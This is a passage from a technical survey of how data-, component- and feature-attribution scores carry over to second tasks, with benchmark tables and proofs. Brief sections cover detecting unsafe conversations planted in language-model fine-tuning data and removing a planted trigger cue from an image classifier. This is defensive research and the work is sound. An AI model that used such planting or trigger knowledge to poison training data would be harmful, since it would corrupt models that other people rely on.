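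On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65 when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. KNN-Shapley came second with 0.53, and random values scored 0.29, as expected from flagging half of the examples at random (precision 0.2, recall 0.5). Flagging every example would score 0.33, so a method could slightly beat random values here without distinguishing mislabelled examples from correct ones.

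Data-OOB resembles confident learning, a non-attribution baseline. Both check each example's label against predictions from models that did not train on that example, and neither measures the example's effect on other predictions. This probably explains why Data-OOB often did worse than random values at finding the most helpful examples. It gives the highest values to examples that models predict correctly without training on them. These tend to be typical examples with many close neighbours, so removing them does the model little harm.

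AME, the average marginal effect, had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Data-OOB. It is the average change in accuracy from adding an example to a random subset, of random size, of the other examples. To estimate it, researchers train models on many subsets and fit a lasso regression with one weight per example. The lasso penalises large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. The most helpful examples keep their positive weights, but many harmful ones can end up at zero along with ordinary examples. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why AME did poorly at finding faults.

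Two tests can also give different results for the same end of the ranking. AME beat random values when the researchers added the lowest-valued examples first, but not when they flagged wrong labels. The clustering step used for flagging may be the reason. If 940 of 1,000 values are zero, k-means must put all 940 in the same group, so it flags either nearly everything or very little. The accuracy test doesn't need clustering because it uses only the order of the examples.

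### Different faults

LAVA estimates the value of training examples without training a model. It uses optimal transport to find the smallest total distance the examples would have to move to match a validation set. An example's value depends on how this total changes when the example gets more weight.

LAVA was generally the best method for finding noisy features, by a wide margin, but it was no better than random values at finding wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because its default distance measure responds mainly to features. In the spam example, an email full of scrambled text would be far from every validation email, while a normal email with the wrong label would still be close to many of them. DVRL, which uses reinforcement learning to decide how much weight to give each example, was better at finding wrong labels than noisy features. A method that relies on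 the model's errors can miss a little noise in an email's features because the noise may not make the label look wrong.

Similar problems arise with language models. Jiao and colleagues hid unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well several methods could find them, given some known unsafe examples. In a harder version, they also added 66 to 121 safe conversations in which the user makes a similar harmful request but the assistant refuses.

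Gradient similarity, an attribution method, scores a training example by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and that of a known unsafe example. LESS does much the same after rescaling the gradients to reflect how the optimiser used them. The baselines include representation similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, and Wildguard and Llama Guard 3, which are language models that other researchers trained to recognise unsafe text. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sets of unsafe conversations. A random ranking would score just under 0.01.

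| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Representation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

On one of the three sets, gradient similarity in Pythia 1B ranked every unsafe conversation above every harmless one. Adding 100 look-alikes reduced its score from 1.000 to 0.434. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to similarities in style. Representation similarity dropped even further on Llama 3.1 8B, so methods other than attribution share this weakness. Any method that searches for texts similar to the known unsafe ones is likely to find the refusals too.

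### Effects on different things

Mislabel detection usually relies on self-influence, a training example's effect on itself, while leave-one-out correlation tests how well a method predicts effects on other examples. *dattri* tested nine attribution methods on a three-layer network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. None of them predicted leave-one-out effects well, yet most ranked wrong labels above correct ones more often than chance. For logistic regression on the same digits, all nine predicted leave-one-out effects better than chance.

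Part of the failure may come from randomness in training, because the researchers retrained the network only once for each removed example. Averaging over repeated runs takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) averaged over 50 random seeds to measure the effects of just 50 training examples, which required 2,550 training runs of a small language model.

Noise from removing single examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most methods also had a much lower LDS on the network than on logistic regression, and the LDS compares models whose training data differ by far more than one example. As in the earlier tests, the methods may find mislabelled data mostly because their scores reflect the model's error on each example, and there was no ranking by loss for comparison.

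Gradient similarity is an extreme example of how much a method's performance can depend on the task. It is useless for detecting mislabelled data, as explained earlier, but it was one of the best methods in Jiao and colleagues' test of fact tracing, which means finding the training texts behind an answer.

For that test, they changed half of the training statements about each of 20 names or words, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada" wherever it was the answer. They then took questions that the model consistently answered with the false name and tried to find the altered statements responsible. Earlier tests had favoured BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query. They changed the names to try to reduce that advantage.

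The table compares fact tracing with the selection of fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. In the selection task, each method picked 10,000 of 200,000 examples to improve the model's score on a particular exam. The exams included MMLU and GSM8K, which is a set of school mathematics problems. Recall is the share of relevant statements that appeared in the top 50.

| Method | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Fact tracing, recall |
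|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest and highest of three | 59.4 to 60.9 | 59.1 to 60.1 | not tested |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 0.491 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 0.625 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | not tested |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 0.313 |

Gradient similarity had the highest recall, with representation similarity almost level. When used to choose training data, it did worse than all three random selections on both exams. On a third exam, the BBH set of reasoning problems, it scored 65.5, within the random selections' range of 65.3 to 66.3.

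These results are compatible. The examples most similar to an exam question may each help but also resemble one another, so that 10,000 of them teach the model less than a varied selection would. Fact tracing doesn't have this problem, because the aim is to find all the relevant statements, however similar they are.

Gradient similarity did beat random selection in the experiments on pretraining data, where Jiao and colleagues had added some randomness to the selection. A small language model trained on the data it selected averaged 50.26 per cent on seven tests, compared with 49.83 for random selection. Repeating the training usually changed these averages by no more than 0.1. However, the researchers reported each method at its best randomness setting, which slightly favours it over random selection. A classifier that rates how educational a text is did better, at 50.63, with about a tenth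 of the total computation.

Even for a single task, results can depend on which output the researchers attribute. In the search for unsafe conversations, Jiao and colleagues normally computed gradients for the unsafe reply supplied with each known example. When they instead used the unsafe reply that the model wrote to the same prompt, the score for gradient similarity with Pythia 1B fell from 1.000 to 0.003 on one unsafe set and from 0.647 to 0.006 on another. A random ranking would score about the same or more. They explain the drop as the result of noise in the gradients of the model's own replies. The drop matters in practice because an engineer investigating a harmful answer would naturally start from what the model wrote.

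### Different models and TRAK

With logistic regression, influence functions were among the best methods in the *dattri* experiments. With neural networks, TRAK was usually the best.

TRAK treats a trained network as if it were a logistic regression. For each training example i, it takes the log-odds of the correct label, log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to that label. The gradient of the log-odds describes how they would respond to a small change in each parameter. A network may have millions of parameters, so TRAK uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, φᵢ. It then uses these numbers as the example's features. The score of training example i for a test example z is

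τᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) × φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ

where φ(z) is the compressed gradient for z, and Φ is the table of compressed gradients for all the training examples. When z is the training example itself, everything after (1 − pᵢ) is its leverage, computed from gradients instead of the original features.

The researchers also tested mislabel detection on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photos with a ResNet-9, a larger network than the one used for digits. All the methods did much worse on the photos, and only TRAK clearly beat chance. Part of its advantage may come from averaging over as many as 50 networks. Some versions of influence functions also needed too much time or memory to run on the larger networks.

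The kind of network does not fully explain TRAK's lead. Yang and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-9 to test Integrated Influence, but with 1,000 photos, and all their methods had similar AUCs. Differences in training could explain the contrast, since wrong labels are harder to find once a network has memorised them.

### Changing one property at a time

Jiao and colleagues' fact-tracing results conflict with those on an older benchmark, FTRACE. When they ran the same methods on FTRACE with Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 had a recall of 0.866 and gradient similarity had a recall of 0.257. The two benchmarks differ in their texts, questions and facts, so comparing them cannot show why the results conflict.

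Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts. One such fact is that a function with a made-up name always returns the same made-up symbol. Only the fine-tuning documents could have taught the model these facts, so the researchers knew which documents an attribution method should find.

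The number of documents about each fact varied from 1 to 50. Some versions also included an equal number of decoys, which were single lines worded exactly like the test questions and ending in the same answer, but about a different function. The table shows recall for 50 facts, measured as the share of a fact's N documents that appear in the top N. Chance is 0.02 without decoys and 0.01 with them. EK-FAC is a version of influence functions that approximates the Hessian in a form suitable for large networks.

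| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact | 50 documents, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

TRAK and EK-FAC did much worse when more documents covered the same fact, and even worse with decoys. BM25 succeeded largely because each question contained the function's unique name. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut and call for datasets without it. The number of facts mattered less for most methods, although EK-FAC's recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

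The researchers kept the number of training steps about the same, so the model trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each fact had 50. Some of the fall in recall may come from this drop in repetition rather than from the larger number of documents.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to two features of the scores. A document's score is usually an average over all its tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. The few tokens that state the fact therefore count for little. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient for each token is

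∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model has learned a fact well and predicts the answer with a probability of 0.99, the factor (1 − p) shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds gradient.

They corrected this by using the log-odds gradient and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. They tested both changes on the plain product of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and decoys. Recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with the top-ten average alone, to 0.35 with the log-odds gradient alone and to 1.00 with both. On a harder task with invented rules for sorting objects, the same changes raised EK-FAC's average recall only from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00.

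TRAK uses log-odds gradients but then multiplies each score by (1 − p). In the experiments with decoys, this factor was 0.17 to 0.20 for the decoys and 0.007 to 0.009 for the documents that taught the facts, because the model had almost memorised those documents. The decoys therefore got about 20 to 30 times as much weight, which ruined TRAK's performance on this task. The same factor helps in mislabel detection, because a wrong label usually has a low probability and so moves up the ranking.

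### Finding a source or changing an answer

Fact-tracing benchmarks usually score a method by how well it finds texts that state a fact. Removing those texts may not change the model's answer, because the model may have learned it from other texts.

Yu and colleagues tested this using a version of FTRACE with about 1.56 million training examples. They chose 50 facts that a small language model had learned during fine-tuning. FTRACE lists 11,522 training examples that state these facts. They used each ranking to choose 11,522 examples to remove, then fine-tuned the model again and measured how far its accuracy on the 50 facts fell. Models fine-tuned again on all the examples averaged 86 per cent.

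| Examples removed | Share of listed sources removed (%) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All listed sources | 100 | 9 |
| Top of BM25's ranking | 76 | 15 |
| Top of TRAK's ranking | 13 | 8 |
| Top of TRAK's ranking, without (1 − p) | 24 | 40 |
| Top of EK-FAC's ranking | 17 | 30 |
| Top of EK-FAC's ranking, with both changes | 28 | 46 |

BM25 was by far the best at finding the listed sources, but removing the texts it chose did much less damage than removing those EK-FAC chose. Removing every listed source lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Finding texts that state a fact is useful for crediting its source, but stopping a model from giving an answer requires finding the texts on which the answer depends.

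Removing the examples that EK-FAC with both changes ranked highest also lowered accuracy by 14 points on facts outside the 50 but of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. Yu and colleagues attribute this to examples in the ranking that teach the general pattern of such answers. Accuracy on facts of other types changed by at most 4 points.

Jiao and colleagues found a similar gap with the altered names. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient similarity and representation similarity had almost the same recall. The researchers removed the ten statements each method ranked highest for each altered name and retrained the model. The retrained model gave the false answer to 1 per cent of the questions with gradient similarity and 20 per cent with representation similarity.

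The search for unsafe conversations produced the same kind of reversal. On one of the unsafe sets, without look-alikes, Wildguard scored 0.930 and LESS 0.615 with Llama 3.1 8B. Yet removing Wildguard's 30 highest-ranked conversations left the retrained model's rate of fully unsafe answers unchanged at 86 per cent, while removing LESS's top 30 lowered it to 72 per cent. LESS also led to fewer fully unsafe answers than Wildguard in the other eight combinations of model and unsafe set, though sometimes by only two to four points. The researchers averaged over five sets of answers but apparently retrained only one model for each method, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

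## Component and feature scores carried over to a second task

Engineers also reuse component and feature scores for a second task. They might trace a fact to certain layers of a language model and then edit those layers, or take heatmaps that correctly show which parts of an image a classifier relies on and search them for signs of wrong labels. Several studies have tested whether the scores still help with the second task.

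### How causal tracing locates a fact

Causal tracing scores the layers of a language model by how much information about a fact they carry. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The probability of "Seattle" is normally 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers it to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers they put back the representations from the normal run. Those layers score the share of the lost probability that returns:

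tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5.

On average, the largest effects in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, come early in the network and at the last token of the subject. ROME, a method for editing facts, uses this finding to choose where to edit. It changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer.

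### Tracing effects and successful edits

The averages could hide large differences between facts, so Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they chose a false answer, such as Sweden instead of Spain for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and applied ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, would score 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

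Tracing effects were a poor guide to which layer to edit. The correlation between tracing effects and edit scores was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added most when the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt,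 a task that closely resembles tracing but has little practical use.

Tracing and editing concern the same fact and layers, but tracing restores existing information to a damaged run, while editing adds new information to an intact one. Suppose three layers contribute 1, 4 and 1 to a model's score for "Seattle", and its score for "Paris" is 0. Tracing would point to the middle layer, but an edit that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" would change the answer whichever layer it was made in. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they did not test, that layers add information step by step, so an edit to one can override what others have added.

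Their experiments covered two language models and short factual statements. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), most editing research covers such facts because they are the easiest to test, so it is unclear whether the findings apply to other things a model learns.

### Later tests on language models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the comparison on models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Park and Jo located facts in three ways: by causal tracing, by multiplying each layer's activity by its gradient, and by setting the output of groups of layers to zero. The three methods largely agreed, and across layers the other two had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with causal tracing.

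Editing success closely followed the tracing effects in the model LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but not in Dream (0.33), where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Agreement between attribution methods therefore didn't guarantee that any of them would reliably show where to edit. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages over many facts. A layer can be good for editing on average even if tracing doesn't predict which facts are easiest to edit there.

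Tracing did better at finding the right token to edit. In both models, edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where tracing effects were also largest. Park and Jo still chose the layers to edit by trying them out.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, conversely asked whether a successful edit at some location shows that the model stores the behaviour there. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. They scored each head by how well a simple classifier could use its activity to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 highest-scoring heads.

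A standard edit shifts the activity of the selected heads in the direction that separates true answers from false ones. This made the model's answers more truthful and informative, and the same kind of edit at 16 random heads had much less effect. The comparison is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it seemed, because the edit and the scores relied on the same measurements of activity. The edit was therefore likely to be weak at any head where the classifier had done badly.

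Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. The researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were just as effective, and none of the five had a high classifier score. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores a behaviour at the edited location, even if a cruder edit fails elsewhere.

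Other researchers still find localisation useful, but also test the weights themselves. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) tries to make models that handle both text and images forget particular people. It distinguishes layers that take part in producing an answer from layers where an edit can remove the information. It combines causal tracing with two other tests, one of which transplants weights, and reports that the layers these tests identified were important for selectively forgetting the chosen people.

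### Editing by ablation

Shah and colleagues defend localisation with an editing method that uses their regression scores, called COAR (component attribution via regression), and only switches components off. They first tested the scores by switching off a random 5 per cent of the 22,720 filters in an image classifier. The outputs predicted from the scores had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for the best alternative, scores from ablating one filter at a time.

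To edit a model, they choose target images, whose predictions should change, and reference images, whose predictions should not. For each component i, they calculate

τᵢ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the component's scores, n is the number of images, and T and R stand for target and reference. This is the statistic of a t-test for a difference between two means. Components with very negative values hold back the right answer on the target images more than on the others, so switching them off should help. To make a model forget something, they switch off those with the highest values.

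The table shows five edits. Accuracy is for the images that each edit was meant to affect.

| Aim | Components switched off | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 (0.04%) | 66 | 20 |
| Improve the worst-served group of bird photos | 210 (0.9%) | 64 | 83 |
| Improve the worst-served group of faces | 26 (0.1%) | 47 | 85 |
| Ignore a planted blue square that triggers the answer "airplane" | 25 (1%) | 37 | 84 |
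| Ignore misleading text added to photos | 300 (0.4%) | 51 | 89 |

Most of the edits had little effect on other images, although the face classifier lost 5 percentage points of overall accuracy. The bird and face edits needed only 20 examples from each group, and the blue square edit needed only ten pairs of photos with and without the square. The edit against misleading text used text the researchers had added digitally, but it also raised accuracy on photos of real written labels from 54 to 86 per cent.

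The two tasks are almost the same, since both depend on the effect of switching components off. They differ mainly in that the first test used large random sets of components, while the edits used small, carefully chosen ones. The scores could have failed on such unusual sets, so the edits are a real test. Like pruning, though, each edit mainly tests one end of the ranking.

Hase and colleagues found tracing of little use even for erasing facts, probably because they edited the model differently. Their methods searched for new weights, and such a search can find a way to suppress "Seattle" from any layer. Ablation can only remove what a component already contributes, so the location matters. In the three-layer example, ablating the middle layer lowers the score for "Seattle" by 4, while ablating either of the others lowers it by 1.

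*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar match in language models. It traces capabilities to attention heads and shows that ablating those heads damages the capabilities. It aims to locate capabilities, whereas unlearning methods must also remove the information reliably.

### What the surviving heads in BERT do

Pruning scores might also help explain a network, if the heads that survive pruning are the ones responsible for understanding language. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested this on BERT, which has 144 attention heads. They fine-tuned it five times on each of nine language tasks, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights of the final layer. They then used the gradient score of Michel and colleagues to remove heads and feed-forward layers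 for as long as the model kept at least 90 per cent of its performance.

Different heads survived in different runs. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values between 0.15 and 0.32. If half of the heads survived each run, two runs would agree on 50 per cent of the heads by chance and on about 58 to 66 per cent at these kappa values. Most heads had similarly low scores, so many of them could be removed with about equal success, and small differences determined which ones were removed.

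The scores may still be right for any one run, because each run produced a different model and a head may matter in one but not in another. That makes it risky to describe a head's role in BERT from a single pruning experiment. Grosse and Backes (2020) found similar instability in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, when they looked for small subnetworks that train well on their own. Each training run led to a different subnetwork, even with the same starting weights.

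Some parts of BERT survived all five runs of a task. For most tasks, these parts contained only 10 to 26 per cent of the model's weights, yet on their own they scored only about 10 points lower on average than the full model. Prasanna and colleagues checked whether the surviving heads had recognisable language functions. Many heads in BERT attend mainly to the next or previous word, or to punctuation, which requires little knowledge of language. The researchers trained a small image classifier to recognise such patterns and assumed that any other head might do something more interesting.

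The correlation between a head surviving every pruning run and having a potentially interesting pattern was 0.015, or 0.025 after adjustment for the size of each word's representation. There is no sign that pruning selects heads with functions people would recognise. However, the pattern classifier makes mistakes, which would weaken any real correlation, and several heads may together do something that none does alone.

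Pruning BERT and explaining how it processes language both involve identifying which heads matter. Pruning can use any set of heads that keeps accuracy high, but an explanation requires heads that do the same identifiable work in every run. Even the heads that pruning removed were still useful. When the researchers built networks mostly from these heads, restored the original weights and fine-tuned them again, the networks matched some older language models on average.

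### Top-ranked features and decision flips

When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know what to change. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether a high attribution score from LIME or SHAP identifies a feature worth changing, using three datasets about income and credit.

They used two programs that search for counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that the model puts in the other class. Earlier flip tests deleted features in order of their scores, whereas these programs can set a feature to any allowed value. For each of the three top-ranked features, the researchers measured

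necessity = the share of requested flips found by changing only that feature

sufficiency = the share found by changing any features − the share found with that feature fixed

If fixing a feature makes flips impossible, that feature is enough to hold the prediction in place, and its sufficiency is high.

On German-Credit, which has 20 features, no top-ranked feature had a necessity above 50 per cent, and many were below 30 per cent. Changing the 17 lower-ranked features together produced nearly all the requested flips. Sufficiency was close to zero on German-Credit and on the income data, because the programs could easily flip predictions without changing the top feature.

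LendingClub was a partial exception. Its top feature is usually the grade that the lender gives each loan. Changing the grade alone was almost always enough when the researchers asked for one flip per person, but its necessity dropped when they asked for more. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because the grade has seven levels and changing it alone gives at most six alternatives. When the researchers ask for eight, the score therefore cannot exceed 75 per cent.

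Comparing one feature with 17 also favours the 17, but even changing all three top features together did not always produce the requested flips. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the scores carried some information about flips.

A small model from the paper shows why the tasks differ. It outputs yes if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. If both are 1, the sum is 0.55, and LIME and SHAP rank x₁ much higher because it contributes more. Yet lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 flips the output. A flip depends on how much the feature contributes, how close the prediction is to the boundary and how far the feature can move.

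*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) makes a similar criticism of SHAP. Using credit data and spam emails, it compares SHAP's top one to nine features with sets chosen by its own method, which ranks features by sufficiency. The sets chosen by sufficiency gave more informative explanations at every size. This is expected because the comparison measures the property the method was designed to find, but it does show that SHAP's ranking could be improved for this task.

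### Heatmaps and wrong labels

Data attribution can often find mislabelled training images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined whether feature attribution can also help find them. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10 per cent of the training labels flipped. They then compared each mislabelled image's heatmap from this network with its heatmap from a network trained on the correct label.

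The two heatmaps looked much alike for every method tested, with average visual similarity ranging from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. One likely reason is that the pixels showing a dog matter to the network whether the label is "dog" or "bird". Self-influence responds to a conflict between the label and what the network learned from other images, but a heatmap only shows which pixels affected the output.

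Heatmaps did better at revealing a shortcut. The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and the network learned to rely on the backgrounds. They compared the heatmaps with two answer keys, one that weighted all of the background equally and one that gave more weight to the parts that scored highest when the background appeared without an animal. All methods had similarities between 0.78 and 0.98 with the second key. VarGrad scored highest on that key but only 0.08 on the first, so the ranking of methods depended heavily on the choice of key.

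Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether 54 people could spot faulty models. Participants saw dog photos with a model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They rejected models trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended it.

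### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in the backgrounds experiment knew which shortcut to look for, but engineers checking a new model usually don't. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on X-rays and dog photos in which one class had a planted cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed more than 85 per cent of the predictions to that class.

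For X-rays of hands, heatmaps of tagged images scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a key that gave all the credit to the tag. But the scores were still 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored the tag, so an engineer could see a highlighted tag and wrongly conclude that the network depended on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which is much harder to see in a heatmap.

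If the engineer looks only at images without the tag, no heatmap can highlight it. For three of the four methods, heatmaps of these images still differed considerably between networks that relied on the tag and networks that didn't. But an engineer with only one network has no second heatmap to compare.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers in the same way as before, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. They tested SmoothGrad, a heatmap method; influence functions, which showed the most influential training images; and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

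| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. All three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but influence functions lowered the sound model's rating just as much, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general rather than helping them detect the fault. The faulty model's median rating fell below 3 only among people who had both the warning and TCAV. This success depended on knowing what to test, because TCAV needs a user who already suspects a particular concept.

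Confirming a suspected shortcut and discovering an unknown one both require scores that respond to the cue. To discover one, someone must also choose images that contain the cue, notice it among everything else the scores highlight, and realise that it has no proper connection with the answer.

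## What can be proved about carrying a score from one task to another

The experiments described so far show scores failing at a second task for particular models and data, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. One short proof shows that a certain score can never work for a certain task, and several longer ones show that even correct scores can be insufficient to answer a second question.

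### Cosine similarity and wrong labels

Gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between two gradients, did well at tracing facts but cannot find wrong labels through self-influence, which compares a gradient with itself. An appendix to *dattri* gives the proof. For any example whose loss has a gradient g other than zero,

cos(g, g) = (g · g) / (‖g‖ × ‖g‖)

= ‖g‖² / ‖g‖² = 1

Every example scores 1, whether its label is right or wrong, so the ranking is arbitrary and its expected AUC is 0.5.

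Ignoring the gradients' lengths matters less when a task depends on their directions. In the *dattri* experiments, the same cosine similarity had an above-chance linear datamodeling score (LDS) for logistic regression and a small neural network, but not for larger networks.

The proof rules out only the combination of cosine similarity and self-influence. Cosine similarity could still find a wrong label if engineers compared the suspect email with a similar one whose label is known to be right. In logistic regression, the gradient of an email's loss is (p − y)x, where x is the list of features, p is the predicted probability of spam, and y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. If two emails have the same features but opposite labels, their gradients point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1.

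### Identical values, different best choices

Data Shapley depends on a performance function v, where v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the set S, such as its accuracy on a separate validation set. With n training examples, the value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × the sum over k from 0 to n − 1 of [the average of v(S and i) − v(S) over all sets S of k other examples]

Engineers often choose training data by keeping the examples with the highest values. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied whether these values can be used to tell which of two datasets is better. They considered any rule, possibly randomized, that uses only the values to decide whether the first dataset is worse than the second. Such a rule has two guaranteed success rates. One is its lowest probability of a right answer over all performance functions v for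 which the first dataset is worse, and the other is its lowest probability over those for which it is not. Guessing gives two rates that add up to 1, and Wang and colleagues proved that no rule can exceed this sum without assumptions about v.

Their example has three owners of training data and a validation set with three equal parts, A, B and C. In the "separate" case, each owner has the data for a different part. In the "duplicate" case, owners 1 and 2 have the same data for A and B, and owner 3 has the data for C. We can add a "complementary" case, in which owner 1 has the emails for A and B, owner 2 has their labels, and neither is useful without the other. The table shows the model's performance for each choice of owners.

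| Owners | Separate | Duplicate | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the duplicate case, owner 1 adds 2/3 when alone. It adds either 0 or 2/3 when joining one other owner, an average of 1/3, and 0 when joining both. Its value is the average of these three amounts, (2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for every owner in all three cases.

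Yet the pair {1, 2} is as good as {1, 3} in the separate case, worse in the duplicate case and better in the complementary case. A rule whose only inputs are three values of 1/3 must treat all three cases alike. If it ranks {1, 2} below {1, 3} with probability h, it is right with probability h in the duplicate case and 1 − h in the complementary case, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

Let u(S) be 1 if S contains exactly one of owners 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. Whichever of the two joins first raises u by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1, so both have a Shapley value of zero for u. Adding u/3 to the separate case gives the duplicate case, and subtracting it gives the complementary case, so the performance changes while the Shapley values stay the same. The general proof also adds functions whose Shapley values are zero. Many such changes are possible because ten examples have only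 ten values but 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own performance. Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out effects and to Data Banzhaf, which averages an example's contribution over all subsets with equal weight.

They also prove that every possible list of values is compatible with either dataset being better, but this stronger result assumes that performance can take any real value. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so some lists of values do settle which dataset is better. For example, if accuracy is 0 without any training data and owner 1 has a value of 1, then adding owner 1 must always raise accuracy from 0 to 1, so the values determine the accuracy of every dataset.

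### Why planted errors favour Data Shapley

Wang and colleagues also describe a situation in which Data Shapley must succeed. They divide the training data into clean and bad examples and assume that replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set. For a clean example j and a bad example i, the difference φⱼ − φᵢ is a sum of

v(S and j) − v(S and i)

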